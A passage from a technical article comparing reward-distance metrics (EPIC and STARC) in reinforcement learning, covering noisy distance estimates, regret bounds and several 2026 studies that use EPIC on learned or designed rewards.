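| True reward plus a weaker second target | small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

Skalse and colleagues argue that estimates in the correct order, like these, are enough for ranking rewards. They attribute the errors to summing absolute values, which makes all noise count as distance. The figures fit this explanation. A distance of d on this scale corresponds to a correlation of 1 − d²/2, so the estimates imply correlations of 0.60 for the shaped copy and −0.46 for the negative, where the correct values are 1 and −1. Noise in both representatives weakens every correlation, here by about half, and so moves all the distances towards 1.41, the distance at zero correlation.

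The value network, which EPIC does not need, is a likely source of the noise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a state adds up rewards over roughly 100 steps, so a 1 per cent error in the value can be as large as the reward for one step.

Someone who uses a cut-off would be misled by relying on the order alone. The reward with a second target had an estimated distance of 1.26, much closer to a random reward's than to the shaped copy's, although its main term is still the distance to the original target. The estimated distances are therefore not a reliable guide to how much regret to expect, even though the theorems bound regret by the exact distances. An appendix to *STARC* describes two further test rewards, including one that equals the true reward on every possible transition and is random elsewhere, but the published table doesn't give their distances.

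### EPIC on learned rewards since 2025

STARC distances have since been useful mainly in theoretical work. Skalse and Abate used them in 2024 to study how wrong an inferred reward can be when the observer's model of the demonstrator is mistaken. Recent experiments with learned or automatically written rewards still use EPIC, and none of those described here repeats the 2023 regret test.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) contains the experiment closest to a test of whether EPIC predicts performance. The paper compares four methods that repeatedly propose a reward function, train a policy on it and revise it. It runs them on ten robot-manipulation tasks and four tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, with ten repetitions of five rounds each, and measures the EPIC distance between the best reward of each round and the task's published reference reward.

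On the manipulation tasks, rewards from three methods had EPIC distances of about 0.2 from the reference, and those from the fourth about 0.3, while random rewards had 0.65. On the MuJoCo tasks, the methods' distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, and random rewards had 0.74. EPIC distance therefore separated designed rewards from random ones. But further rounds didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference, and distance did not predict the benchmark score. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the MuJoCo tasks, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

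This result doesn't show which of EPIC's errors is responsible, if either is. The comparison includes only the best reward from each round, which omits the bad rewards that a distance could most easily identify. It samples transitions from a competent policy, so parts of the reward that matter early in training may barely affect the distance. The benchmark score isn't the return under the reference reward, and a reward can lead to a high score without resembling the reference. Computing a STARC distance on the same rewards would show whether redistribution explains any of the missing correlation.

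A second study uses EPIC as the score itself. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model predicts how far an agent has progressed towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark measures the EPIC distance between the predictions and the true progress along each run, then averages over runs. Because these rewards depend only on states, EPIC has a simple form. If R(s) is the reward for being in state s, EPIC's representative is

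R(s) + γR(s') − R(s) − γE[R(S)] = γ(R(s') − E[R(S)]).

The first and third terms cancel, so the distance depends only on the correlation between the two rewards over states. That correlation measures how well predicted progress rises and falls with actual progress, which is a sensible test of a prediction.

Rewards that depend only on states can still differ in ways that don't affect behaviour. In the coin game, suppose one reward gives 1 in H and another gives 1 in T. Their EPIC distance is 1, the maximum, but the agent can't influence the coin, so all policies are equally good under each reward and the STARC distance is 0. A score based on EPIC therefore penalises errors about things the agent can't control as heavily as errors about things it can.

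*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports large distances that have another cause. In the Reacher simulation, an arm can reach the same point in more than one configuration, and the method learns separate rewards for the different strategies. The true reward depends on the fingertip's distance from the target, not on the configuration. A reward learned from one strategy penalises the others, so its EPIC distance from the true reward is high. Combining the learned rewards by taking the largest at each transition reduced the distance.

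In this case EPIC detects a real difference, because a reward that penalises a different way of bending the arm ranks policies differently from the true reward. A STARC distance should detect it too. The difference would not harm the performance of an agent that only had to reach the target and always found the best policy for its one strategy. It would matter if an obstacle blocked that strategy, since the learned reward would still penalise the alternatives.
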